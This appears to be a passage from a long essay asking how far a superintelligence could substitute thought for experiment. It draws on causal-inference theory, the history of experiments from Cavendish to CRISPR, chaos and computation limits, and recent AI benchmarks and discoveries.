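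Someone who knows the answers at one level can work out the answers at the levels below it. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that answers at a lower level do not, in general, determine those above. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats each lower level as a projection of the one above. Different answers at the higher level can have the same projection, just as different objects can cast the same shadow.

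Even experiments leave open some questions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that in a large trial half the patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have lived. If nothing distinguishes the two kinds of patient beforehand, both accounts fit the trial, but they differ on whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

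In 2022, Elias Bareinboim and three co-authors published a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. It covers systems with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, in which fixed rules and some random inputs determine every variable. For almost all such systems, complete knowledge of one level leaves something at the next level undetermined. For example, there is another system that matches every observation but responds differently to an intervention. Exceptions exist, but a system picked at random from the whole continuous range has zero probability of being one.

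The theorem already assumes that the reasoner knows the lower level perfectly, so greater intelligence or more data of the same kind cannot overcome the limit. But it also assumes no knowledge of how the system works, and it applies to a level as a whole rather than each question within it. A reasoner who knows part of the causal structure can often answer a particular question about the effect of an intervention from observations alone.

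Observation can sometimes show what an intervention would do, which researchers call a collapse of the causal hierarchy. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes such a collapse in language models, where the hierarchy's three levels (observation, intervention and counterfactuals) take the same form for questions about the effect of the prompt. Nothing inside the model influences the prompt, so seeing a prompt is equivalent to setting one. Researchers can say this because they know how the model works.

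### Counting the experiments

A reasoner that can't avoid experiments may still need fewer of them. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many it takes to find every causal relation among N variables. By an experiment, they mean setting some of the variables at random and recording the values of the rest.

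An experimenter who can set only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case. Choosing each experiment in the light of earlier results does not lower that figure. An experimenter who can set any number at once needs only

⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 variables that is 10 experiments instead of 999, and for 1,024 variables it is 11 instead of 1,023.

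Testing many pairs of variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed. If the experimenter sets A and leaves B free, any direct link that remains between them must run from A to B. Leaving both free reveals whether there is a link but often not its direction, and setting both reveals nothing about the pair. The experimenter therefore has to make sure that, for every pair, at least one experiment sets one variable and leaves the other free.

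One way to choose the experiments is to number the variables in binary. The experimenter first sets every variable whose first digit is 1, then every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment sets one of the two variables but not the other. Numbering 1,000 variables from 0 to 999 takes ten digits, so they need ten experiments. With 1,024 variables, one number is all ones. The experimenter would set that variable every time and never see whether anything influences it, so they would also need a round of observation in which they set nothing.

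These figures are optimistic. They assume that the data show perfectly which variables are related, so in practice each of the ten experiments may require thousands of trials. They also assume there are no feedback loops, biased samples or hidden common causes. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that if there are hidden common causes, N experiments are enough when each sets one variable, and 2 log₂ N are enough when each can set many, or about 20 for 1,000 variables. The two-lamp example fits the conjecture, since it took two experiments to tell all three wirings apart.

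The ten experiments also require setting about 500 variables at once, each independently of the others. The formula gives about 42 experiments if the experimenter can set only 100 variables at once, and about 265 if the experimenter can set only 10. Whether a laboratory can control 500 genes independently depends on its equipment as well as on reasoning.

Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of experiments needed, according to Eberhardt and colleagues, whose result is for someone who starts with no idea which variables might affect which. A superintelligence that had read all of biology could rule out most of the possible links among 1,000 genes before doing any experiments. It would need none only if it could already tell from what it knew whether each remaining link exists.

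### What it took Cavendish to isolate one variable

Gravity is harder to intervene on than a lamp, whose wire can be cut, but physicists had a good reason to try. If gravity were twice as strong and every mass half as large, every planet and moon would move exactly as it does now. So astronomers could never work out the Earth's mass in kilograms just by watching the sky, however well they understood Newton's theory. They needed to measure the pull of an object whose mass they already knew.

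In 1774 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne measured how far Schiehallion, a mountain in Scotland, pulled a plumb line from the vertical. The results implied that the Earth was about 4.5 times as dense as water, compared with the modern figure of 5.5. Maskelyne couldn't move the mountain or see inside it, so the calculation relied on an estimate of the density of its rock.

Henry Cavendish used masses that he could weigh and move. In 1797 and 1798 he hung a wooden rod about 1.8 metres long from a thin wire, with a lead ball of 0.73 kg at each end, and placed a lead ball of 158 kg near each of the small ones. The pull between neighbouring balls was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ newtons, or one part in 50 million of the small ball's weight. He then swung the large balls round to the other side of the small ones, which reversed the pull, and measured how far the rod turned.

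The rod's movement would be evidence about gravity only if nothing else changed when the large balls moved. Cavendish's body heat could have stirred the air enough to spoil the measurement, so he stayed outside the closed room, moved the balls with ropes and pulleys, and read the rod's position through telescopes in the walls. He also warmed the large balls to see how much air currents affected the rod, and replaced iron supports with copper ones in case magnetism was moving it.

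Cavendish reported that the Earth was 5.48 times as dense as water. The figure should have been 5.45, but he made an arithmetic error. A superintelligence would not have made that error, and it might have designed a better balance at the first attempt. But it would still have needed to measure the gravitational pull between the weights, and to check that air and magnetism weren't disturbing its apparatus.

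### Finding causes without an experiment

Sometimes a suitable change happens without an experimenter. In the 1850s two companies supplied water to the same streets of south London. One, Lambeth, moved its intake up the Thames in 1852 to escape the city's sewage, and the other didn't. During the cholera epidemic of 1854 the physician John Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among the other company's customers, and 37 per 10,000 among Lambeth's. Neighbouring houses differed in little except their water, so the comparison was nearly as good as an experiment.

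Economists and doctors often look for natural experiments, and a superintelligence could probably find many more in existing records. This may be the best reason to expect that it could learn about causes from fixed data. But it could not choose which natural experiments had happened, and the records would contain none on a drug that nobody has made yet.

Patterns among three or more variables can also reveal the direction of cause. Rain and a sprinkler on a timer occur independently, but each is correlated with wet grass. If wet grass caused either of them, rain and the sprinkler would tend to occur together. They don't, so both must cause the wet grass, provided there are no hidden causes and no influences that happen to cancel out. In the worst case that Eberhardt and colleagues considered, every variable is linked to every other, so no such pattern appears.

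With only two variables, a reasoner can sometimes infer which one causes the other by assuming that an effect is its cause plus noise, and that the noise has the same distribution whatever the value of the cause. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y is X plus 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. For any value of X, there are two equally likely values of Y. But if Y is 1, X must be 1, and if Y is 7, X must be 6, while any value of Y in between leaves two possible values of X. Someone who makes the assumption can therefore conclude that X causes Y.

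The method fails when the scatter looks the same from both directions. This happens when the variables have a straight-line relationship and everything follows a bell curve. It also happens with the two lamps, where the chance of a mismatch is 10% whichever lamp one starts from. The observations also can't confirm the assumption, because a machine in which Y causes X, with noise that vanishes at the ends, would produce the same numbers as the die and the coin. A superintelligence might know better than people when such an assumption is safe, but part of that knowledge would come from systems that somebody had already tested.

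### Learning from other people's experiments

A reader who never runs an experiment can still learn from other people's. For example, a report that somebody turned X on and Y lit up gives the reader information about the effect of an intervention. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether such records could also teach an AI system how to experiment for itself.

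Lampinen and colleagues simulated systems with five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links in every round. In the training records, an expert set each variable in turn, watched the effects, and then used what it had found to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The AI agent learned only by imitating these records, which included no system in which D influenced E, even indirectly.

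The agent then experimented on new systems in which E depended mainly on D or on something that acted through D. It found the link and came close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as going by correlation or repeating whichever action had raised the chosen variable most. In tests with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any round, the agent was told which five mattered and learned to test only those, even when it had never seen that set tested.

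So a reader can learn a general method from records and apply it to a causal link that the records don't contain. But the agent still had to run experiments on each new system. In a follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues found that observation alone was not enough. The new systems also closely resembled the old ones, with the same five variables and the same kinds of action.

A superintelligence that had only the scientific literature might settle many open questions about causes by combining the results of recorded experiments. But if a system had never been tested and differed in relevant ways from those that had, the superintelligence might know which experiment it needed but have no way to run it.

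### AI systems that choose what to measure

Language models get most of their knowledge from reading, and since 2025 several research groups have tested how well the models choose their own observations and experiments. In *Gravity-Bench-v1*, Koblischke, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents simulated pairs of stars and asked questions such as what one star's maximum speed was. The agents could choose up to 100 times at which to learn the stars' positions, but they couldn't disturb the stars, so the test covers only observation.

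The timing of observations can matter a great deal. In some simulations, gravity departed slightly from Newton's law, and the task was to find by how much. The researchers' own method was off by more than 1,000% when it used 100 evenly spaced observations, while an expert solution using 70 carefully planned ones came within 1.7% of the correct value.

| Model | Correct with up to 100 observations | Observations used on average | Correct with the full record |
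|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 49.4% | 33 | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.5% | 24 | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.5% | 12 | 36.1% |

The gap between the two scores probably understates how hard it is to choose observations well. With the full record, an answer had to be within 5% of the truth, but with limited observations the researchers accepted errors of up to 70% on the hardest tasks. The models also left most of their allowed observations unused. They tended to stop as soon as they had a plausible answer, even though checking it would not have lowered their score.

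In Zheng, Tam and colleagues' *NewtonBench* (2025), agents can intervene by choosing experiments, and they must work out a hidden equation. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics, each based on an altered version of a known law so that remembering the textbook isn't enough. Papernotes' summary of the research, also titled *NewtonBench*, reports that GPT-5 did best, with 75.9% of its equations correct overall but only 40.3% in the most complex systems.

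Zheng and colleagues found that noise in the measurements made the models perform much worse. Some of the stronger models also did worse when they could run code, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for an inferior equation. So in both benchmarks, some models ran too few tests given how well they reasoned.

These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and later systems may well do better. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) tests newer models on NewtonBench, but without noise, which is one of the main difficulties. As *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the benchmark's agent also knows from the start which variables are relevant, whereas Cavendish had to think of air currents and magnetism himself.

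### ARC-AGI-3 and the number of actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a test that compares AI systems with people more directly. Players are given simple games on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or stated goal, so they have to work out what to do by trying things. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed it the first time they saw it.

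The score for a completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. An AI system that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. Only actions in the game count, and the system can think for as long as it likes between them. The score therefore reflects how far thinking can replace trying things out.

The foundation calculates its main results on games that it keeps private:

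| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The set-up is the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard version, the model remembers earlier moves only through the notes it keeps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% because the two scores come from different set-ups.

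The set-up also makes a large difference to other models' scores. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard set-up. This suggests some earlier failures came from losing track of what past actions had revealed, not from an inability to work out the rules.

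In the Provider Adapter runs at its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could complete the games.

The reduction in exploration alone may be larger, because some actions are necessary even for a player who knows the game perfectly. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 40 actions, a person takes 100, and an AI takes 48. The AI used about half as many actions in total, but only 8 unnecessary ones compared with the person's 60. ARC Prize's average doesn't separate the two kinds of action, so we can't tell from it how close Astra came to needing no exploration.

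Familiarity may explain some of these gains. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was trained after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle before making a move, because the puzzle used common mechanics. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below the older Opus 4.8. Prior knowledge replaced experiments only when the new game resembled old ones, and was otherwise no help or even a hindrance.

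The human comparison also has limits. The people were unselected members of the public, so an expert at such puzzles might have needed fewer actions than the median. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that matching people's efficiency doesn't show that an AI system formed the same ideas or revised them in the same way. That matters less here because the question is how many tests a reasoner needs, whatever its method.

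A bigger difficulty is that the games are much simpler than laboratory science. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, there is a definite way to win, and the designers checked that people could finish within about 20 minutes. A player also starts with a handful of working controls, whereas Cavendish had to build his apparatus and then spent most of a year using it to obtain one number.

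## Calculating an outcome instead of measuring it

Cavendish had to measure the strength of gravity because no known theory predicts it. Other experiments, such as wind-tunnel tests of aircraft, replace a calculation that a reasoner with enough computing power could do.

Some people extend this to nearly every experiment. They point out that the known laws of physics would fit on a postcard, and that the behavior of all ordinary matter follows from them. Scientists needed experiments to find the laws, but on this view any further experiment on ordinary matter only saves computation.

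The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were already known, but that the equations were too complicated to solve. Physicists have discovered many particles since then, but chemists don't need them to explain why petrol burns. Calculation has replaced a good deal of testing. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009.

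A calculation still needs a starting state. Small errors in that state can grow until they spoil the prediction, and an exact calculation may be too large for any computer.

### Facts that no law supplies

The laws of physics describe how matter changes from one moment to the next. To predict what a particular cell will do, a simulation also needs data on what is in the cell now. A human cell contains billions of protein molecules, and its genome is about 3 billion letters long. Those letters result from a long history of accidents and natural selection, and the laws of physics don't specify them.

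Biologists once tried to reason their way to a fact of this kind. In the 1950s they knew that DNA has four kinds of letter and that proteins contain 20 kinds of amino acid, but they didn't know how cells translate one into the other. Francis Crick and two colleagues supposed that three letters stand for one amino acid and that nothing marks where each triplet begins. A cell then couldn't use AAA, because a run of A's can be divided into triplets in several ways. Ruling out AAA and the three triplets like it leaves 60, which fall into 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. A cell could use only one triplet from each set, which gives exactly 20, the number of amino acids.

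Crick's theory was beautiful but wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made a strand of RNA containing only U's. RNA is a working copy of DNA in which the letter U replaces T. They added the strand to a mixture of cell parts and got a protein made of a single amino acid. So cells do use UUU, which Crick's scheme had ruled out.

A superintelligence with the data available in 1957 might have thought of more possible genetic codes and trusted Crick's less. But biologists have since engineered bacteria with altered codes, so chemistry allows more than one, and someone had to find out by experiment which one cells use.

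A superintelligence that simulated the universe from its beginning would still have to look at the real world to find out which history it was in. Quantum events have random outcomes, so the simulation would produce a vast range of possible histories.

To calculate an outcome, a superintelligence would need to know the starting state. Learning that state requires observations more than experiments, and many of the observations already exist. A superintelligence could look up the human genome, for example. It would have more trouble finding out the state of one patient's tumour, or of a society, where the starting state includes what millions of people believe and have promised one another.

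### How quickly small errors grow

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chaos as behaviour that seems random and is sensitive to the tiniest changes in starting conditions, although it follows precise rules. Suppose an error δ₀ in the starting state grows by a factor k at each step. After N steps it is δ₀kᴺ, so it reaches a size Δ that ruins the prediction when

N = log(Δ/δ₀) / log k

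If an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows tenfold with each bounce, it reaches 10 cm after nine bounces. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller delays this by only three bounces, because the number of bounces that can be predicted grows with the logarithm of the precision.

Heninger (2023) works out k for a simplified pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is at least 5 cm. Two parallel paths a small distance d apart strike a disk at slightly different places, where the surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles that angle, so by the next disk the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R,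 which is at least 5.

| Error at the start | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 mm | 7.6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (one atom) | 11.9 |
| 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ m (quantum limit for an 80 g ball) | 22.0 |

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because he thinks Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, rules out anything better than atomic precision. But the principle allows better than atomic precision for something as heavy as a pinball. The smallest spread in the ball's position that quantum mechanics allows after a time t is about √(ħt/m), where m is the ball's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The table's last row gives this spread for an 80 g ball that takes a twentieth of a second to reach the first disk.

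The jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably make the forecast fail well before 22 bounces. The correction helps his argument as much as it hurts it, since making the error ten million times smaller less than doubles the number of bounces that can be forecast.

The weather may be worse. In pinball, a better measurement always buys a slightly longer forecast. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains an argument by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz that air may not allow even this. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in clouds, which grow faster than errors in whole storm systems. Suppose a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 km wide can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes might add three and a half days, halving it again might add half as much, and so on. The total would be

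7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days

however small the boxes became. Palmer says nobody knows whether the exact equations for fluids really behave this way. He puts the average limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks, although it is longer in some conditions than in others.

Palmer also describes a test of Pangu, an AI weather model, by Tobias Selz and George Craig. They compared pairs of forecasts that started from slightly different conditions, and then made the starting difference a thousand times smaller. The tiny differences soon grew in conventional models built on physics, but hardly grew in Pangu. In Pangu's training data the small-scale errors were always about as large as they could get, so the model had no examples of them growing. Someone relying on it would wrongly conclude that much better measurements would allow much longer forecasts.

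Some features of chaotic systems are still predictable. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Oxford on a given afternoon next April, but the average April rainfall is easy to estimate. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, but that in some systems even the averages shift unpredictably.

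### Avoiding chaos or controlling it

Heninger acknowledges that expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim for a ramp that returns it, and avoid the chaotic parts of the table, rather than trying to predict a dozen bounces. Critics replied that this undoes his conclusion, because being unable to predict the bounces doesn't limit a player's score.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a post on the LessWrong forum, adds that the argument would also apply to people, who have achieved a great deal even though chaos limits their planning. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly everything predictable in the world, and nobody has shown this.

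These replies rebut the claim that chaos makes a superintelligence weak, but they do less to show that it could manage without feedback. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), the controller of a chaotic system has to notice that the system is drifting off course and correct it before the error grows too large. In experimental fusion reactors, for example, control systems measure the hot gas and adjust the magnets around it many times a second. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* noted that a controller that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses its influence too. Steering therefore replaces one long prediction with many observations, which a reasoner with fixed data can't make.

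Some methods control an outcome without monitoring it. Shaking the pivot of a double pendulum fast enough keeps the pendulum upright, and the shaking doesn't need to respond to the pendulum's motion. A sound roof keeps out the rain whatever day it rains. But the roof's designer needs to know how heavy the rain can get, and that knowledge comes from past measurements.

It is less clear how far chaos protects people from manipulation. AI Impacts cites experiments that found chaos in single neurons and small networks of them, but researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity in the whole brain show it. Chaos is unmistakable during epileptic seizures, when errors double in less than half a second. AI Impacts concludes that completely predicting or controlling a brain is impossible. That may well be true, but manipulation requires much less than complete control, as skilled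 salesmen show.

### The cost of an exact calculation

Even a perfectly known starting state may take too many numbers to describe for the outcome to be calculated. An electron's spin, for example, has two states, up and down. Two electrons have four combinations of spin states, three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ. An exact quantum description of their spins needs a separate number for every combination, so each added electron doubles the memory required. For 50 electrons that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, or roughly 18 petabytes of computer memory. For 300 it is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

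A quantum computer could hold the state of n such particles in n quantum bits, so it would remove part of this difficulty. But finding the state with the lowest energy, which chemists often want, can be very hard even for a quantum computer.

People can usually ignore most of the 2ⁿ numbers. Particles interact mainly with their neighbours, so distant parts of an object are often nearly independent. People can also use averages. A tyre contains so many air molecules that the pressure is steady, so the tyre's designer needn't follow any of them.

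The size of an approximation's error is hard to know. Density functional theory, one of the most widely used methods in chemistry, replaces the full quantum description with the density of electrons at each point in space. A 1964 theorem shows that this density determines the lowest energy. But nobody knows the exact formula, so chemists use approximate ones. A popular one, B3LYP, contains three numbers that the chemist Axel Becke chose to fit measured energies of atoms and small molecules.

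At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the calculated energy barrier of a reaction changes its predicted speed tenfold. That error is only about 3 parts in 100,000 of the total energy of a water molecule. Chemists can check a faster method against a more accurate calculation, but with the usual accurate method, doubling the size of the molecule multiplies the computation by about 128. For large molecules, they have to compare the faster method with measurements or trust that it works as well as it did on small ones.

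Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, warns that simulations introduce biases of their own. He also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that no purely computational system could discover every truth about nature. His warning doesn't depend on this second argument, which seems weaker because the theorems are about what formal systems can prove. Failing to prove some statement of arithmetic doesn't stop anyone from predicting how a drug will bind.

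Of the three obstacles, greater intelligence would probably do most to reduce the amount of computation needed. People have found much better approximations before, and nobody knows how good the best ones could be.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Calculating the shape from basic physics takes an enormous amount of computation. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.

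Yudkowsky treated AlphaFold 2 as a vindication. *Contra EY*, a 2022 LessWrong post, quotes him recalling critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers, and remarking that one hears this less since AlphaFold 2. He was right about the computing. *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026), an essay on AI and science by a Google executive, says that AlphaFold bypassed simulation from first principles by learning from data. DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

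AlphaFold is much weaker evidence that thought can replace laboratory work, because DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been filling since 1971. Duraisamy notes that measuring one structure by crystallography, the most common method, can take months and cost thousands of dollars. If each structure took one person three months, the training set took more than 40,000 years of work.

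AlphaFold 2 also compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues about the shape. Biologists had to collect those sequences as well.

*Contra EY* noted that AlphaFold 2 gave one stable shape for each protein, although proteins move, and that it didn't cover groups of proteins joined together or the small molecules and metals that attach to them. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, predicts how proteins combine with each other and with DNA, RNA, drugs and metal ions. But it still mostly predicts fixed shapes, and it sometimes produces neat structures for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape.

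The training data explains some of this. According to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Enzymes*, the databases consist overwhelmingly of proteins frozen in one position, often in crystals, but enzymes can change shape dramatically as they work. AlphaFold 3 also seems to have learned less physics than its accuracy suggests. When chemists at the University of Basel altered the pocket where a small molecule attaches to a protein so that the molecule should no longer fit, AlphaFold 3 often still placed it there.

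Designing new proteins is a harder test than predicting the shapes of natural ones. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August 2026, describes how two of the company's models designed proteins to stick to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first instructions. More than 20% of the designs worked, but the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the designs succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. It adds that two outside laboratories did the tests, but the results are Anthropic's own.

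If each design independently had a 20% chance of working, testing 20 of them would give a 99% chance of at least one success. So a single round of laboratory work can be enough, where older methods needed many. That round is still necessary because researchers can't tell from the models which designs will work, and for one target none did. *Contra EY* predicted that even a very capable AI would need decades of experiments to understand proteins well enough to build tiny factories from them. Designing a protein that sticks to a target is far simpler than designing such a factory, and researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively.

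Manyika, who is enthusiastic about AI in science, also mentions breakthroughs on the computer that didn't match reality.

### Robots trained in simulation

Engineers often train robots in simulation, where practice is quick and nothing breaks. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Its engineers couldn't model the hand exactly, so they randomly varied the simulation's friction, cube size and many other features. A controller that works in every version has a good chance of working on the real hand, which is in effect one more version. The hand finished 60% of the attempts that needed 15 face turns, but only 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26.

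Random variation replaces some measurements, but it covers only the features the engineers thought to vary, within ranges they chose partly from experience with real objects.

Researchers at ETH Zurich wanted to use simulation to teach a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk. Newton's mechanics describes the robot's rigid legs well, but its motors contain springs and respond with delays that are hard to model. So the researchers measured how the motors behaved instead of calculating it. They moved the real robot's joints for less than four minutes, recorded more than a million samples, and trained a small neural network to predict the force each motor would produce. A controller trained in simulation with this network walked on the real robot without further training, whereas controllers trained with simpler models of the motors failed.

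This is a good sign for a superintelligence that can run a few experiments. Four minutes of data were so useful because the researchers knew exactly what their simulation lacked. They knew this partly from earlier failed attempts to move from simulation to real robots.

### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

In September 1992, after more than a thousand tests, the United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons to test them. Its weapons laboratories have since relied heavily on supercomputers to judge whether ageing warheads would still work, in a programme called stockpile stewardship. At first sight, simulation has replaced experiment here on an enormous scale.

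The simulations depend on many earlier experiments. Scientists check their programs against records of the old explosions. They also still X-ray imploding metal, heat small targets with lasers, and compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The old records couldn't show how plutonium behaves after a century, because nobody had made any in quantity before the 1940s. To find out sooner, scientists sped up the ageing by mixing in a type of plutonium that decays faster, and measured the result.

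Careful thought did get more out of the old nuclear test records. For decades, weapons designers puzzled over an anomaly in the data that they called the energy-balance problem. Omar Hurricane, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explained it in the 2000s without a new nuclear test.

The same laboratory did much worse when it tried something new. Its National Ignition Facility uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel until the atoms in it fuse. Relying partly on simulations, the laboratory planned by 2012 to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered. It fell far short, and succeeded only in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and redesign. Its physicists had some of the world's best programs and largest computers, but no records of a laser-driven pellet that had worked.

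### The enzyme system found by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. The announcement says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

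Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One copy noticed a row of short repeated sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The row was beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a protein nobody had identified. An expert would have needed weeks or months to do the same search.

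The search used no new measurements and found something in existing data that people had apparently missed. But it relied on a lot of earlier work by biologists, who had collected the samples and read the DNA. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. And the repeats were worth noticing mainly because experiments had shown what similar repeats do in CRISPR.

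Claude may also have had more direct help. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched his group's work. The group had studied these enzymes for four years, used Claude for the last three, and shared key findings with it. Anthropic denies that this accounts for the discovery.

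Telling Claude something in a conversation puts it into later models only if the company trains on that conversation. If the group's findings reached the model, the discovery was partly theirs; otherwise, the public sequences were enough. Anthropic's chief executive says a team at Stanford University independently described a comparable but distinct system, which gives some support to the second possibility.

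Nobody yet knows what the new system does. Anthropic says its first experiments, all carried out by people, suggest that the system might be programmable, like CRISPR, but other scientists have not yet reviewed the results.

Researchers inferred what CRISPR does from DNA sequences before they tested it by experiment. They noticed its repeats in 1987, and in 2005 several groups found that the DNA between the repeats often matched DNA from viruses. Some of them guessed that CRISPR was an immune system, and an experiment on yoghurt bacteria confirmed this in 2007. Another group had suggested in 2006, based on the sequences, that the system acted on the viruses' RNA, but a 2008 experiment on a different bacterium showed it acting on DNA.

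## How far waiting for experiments slows a faster thinker

The yoghurt bacteria used to confirm CRISPR's purpose grow overnight, but experiments on ageing can take years. A laboratory mouse lives two to three years, so finding out whether a drug lengthens its life takes about that long. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, five rounds take more than ten years, even for a reasoner that thinks a thousand times faster than people.

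The need to wait for experiments is the core of Kevin Kelly's case against what he calls thinkism, the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In a 2008 post on The Technium, he responded to a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding in a few hours and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later it mixes the proteins they send, which assemble into a tiny machine that can build better ones. Kelly replied that this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. A computer model of a cell can run faster than the cell, but people have to check the model against real cells, at the pace of real cells. In a later restatement on The Technium, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that solving problems takes imagination, perseverance and experience as well.

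Kelly's argument is hard to answer when the thing under study is slow and each test depends on the last. He overstates it when he says physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a new collider. Einstein learned something new from old records of Mercury's orbit. AlphaFold 2 has since solved much of the protein-folding problem in the scenario Kelly dismissed, but it needed decades of laboratory data to do so.

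*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly on a futurist blog, argues that people are often slow even when only an idea is missing. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody used one to discover cells until the 1660s. The essay also cites the Second World War, when money, people and urgency sped up research, although work on radar and the jet engine had begun earlier. These examples show that some delays come from a lack of thought, but not how much of the delay in modern biology does, since hindsight makes it easy to pick cases where only an idea was missing.

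The essay accepts that physical tests are still needed, and suggests running them faster, on a smaller scale and in parallel, and making better choices about what to test. It describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Drug companies have had machines like this since the 1990s. Yet the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. One likely reason is that these machines often test a compound on an isolated protein, which is a poor guide to how the compound will act in a patient.

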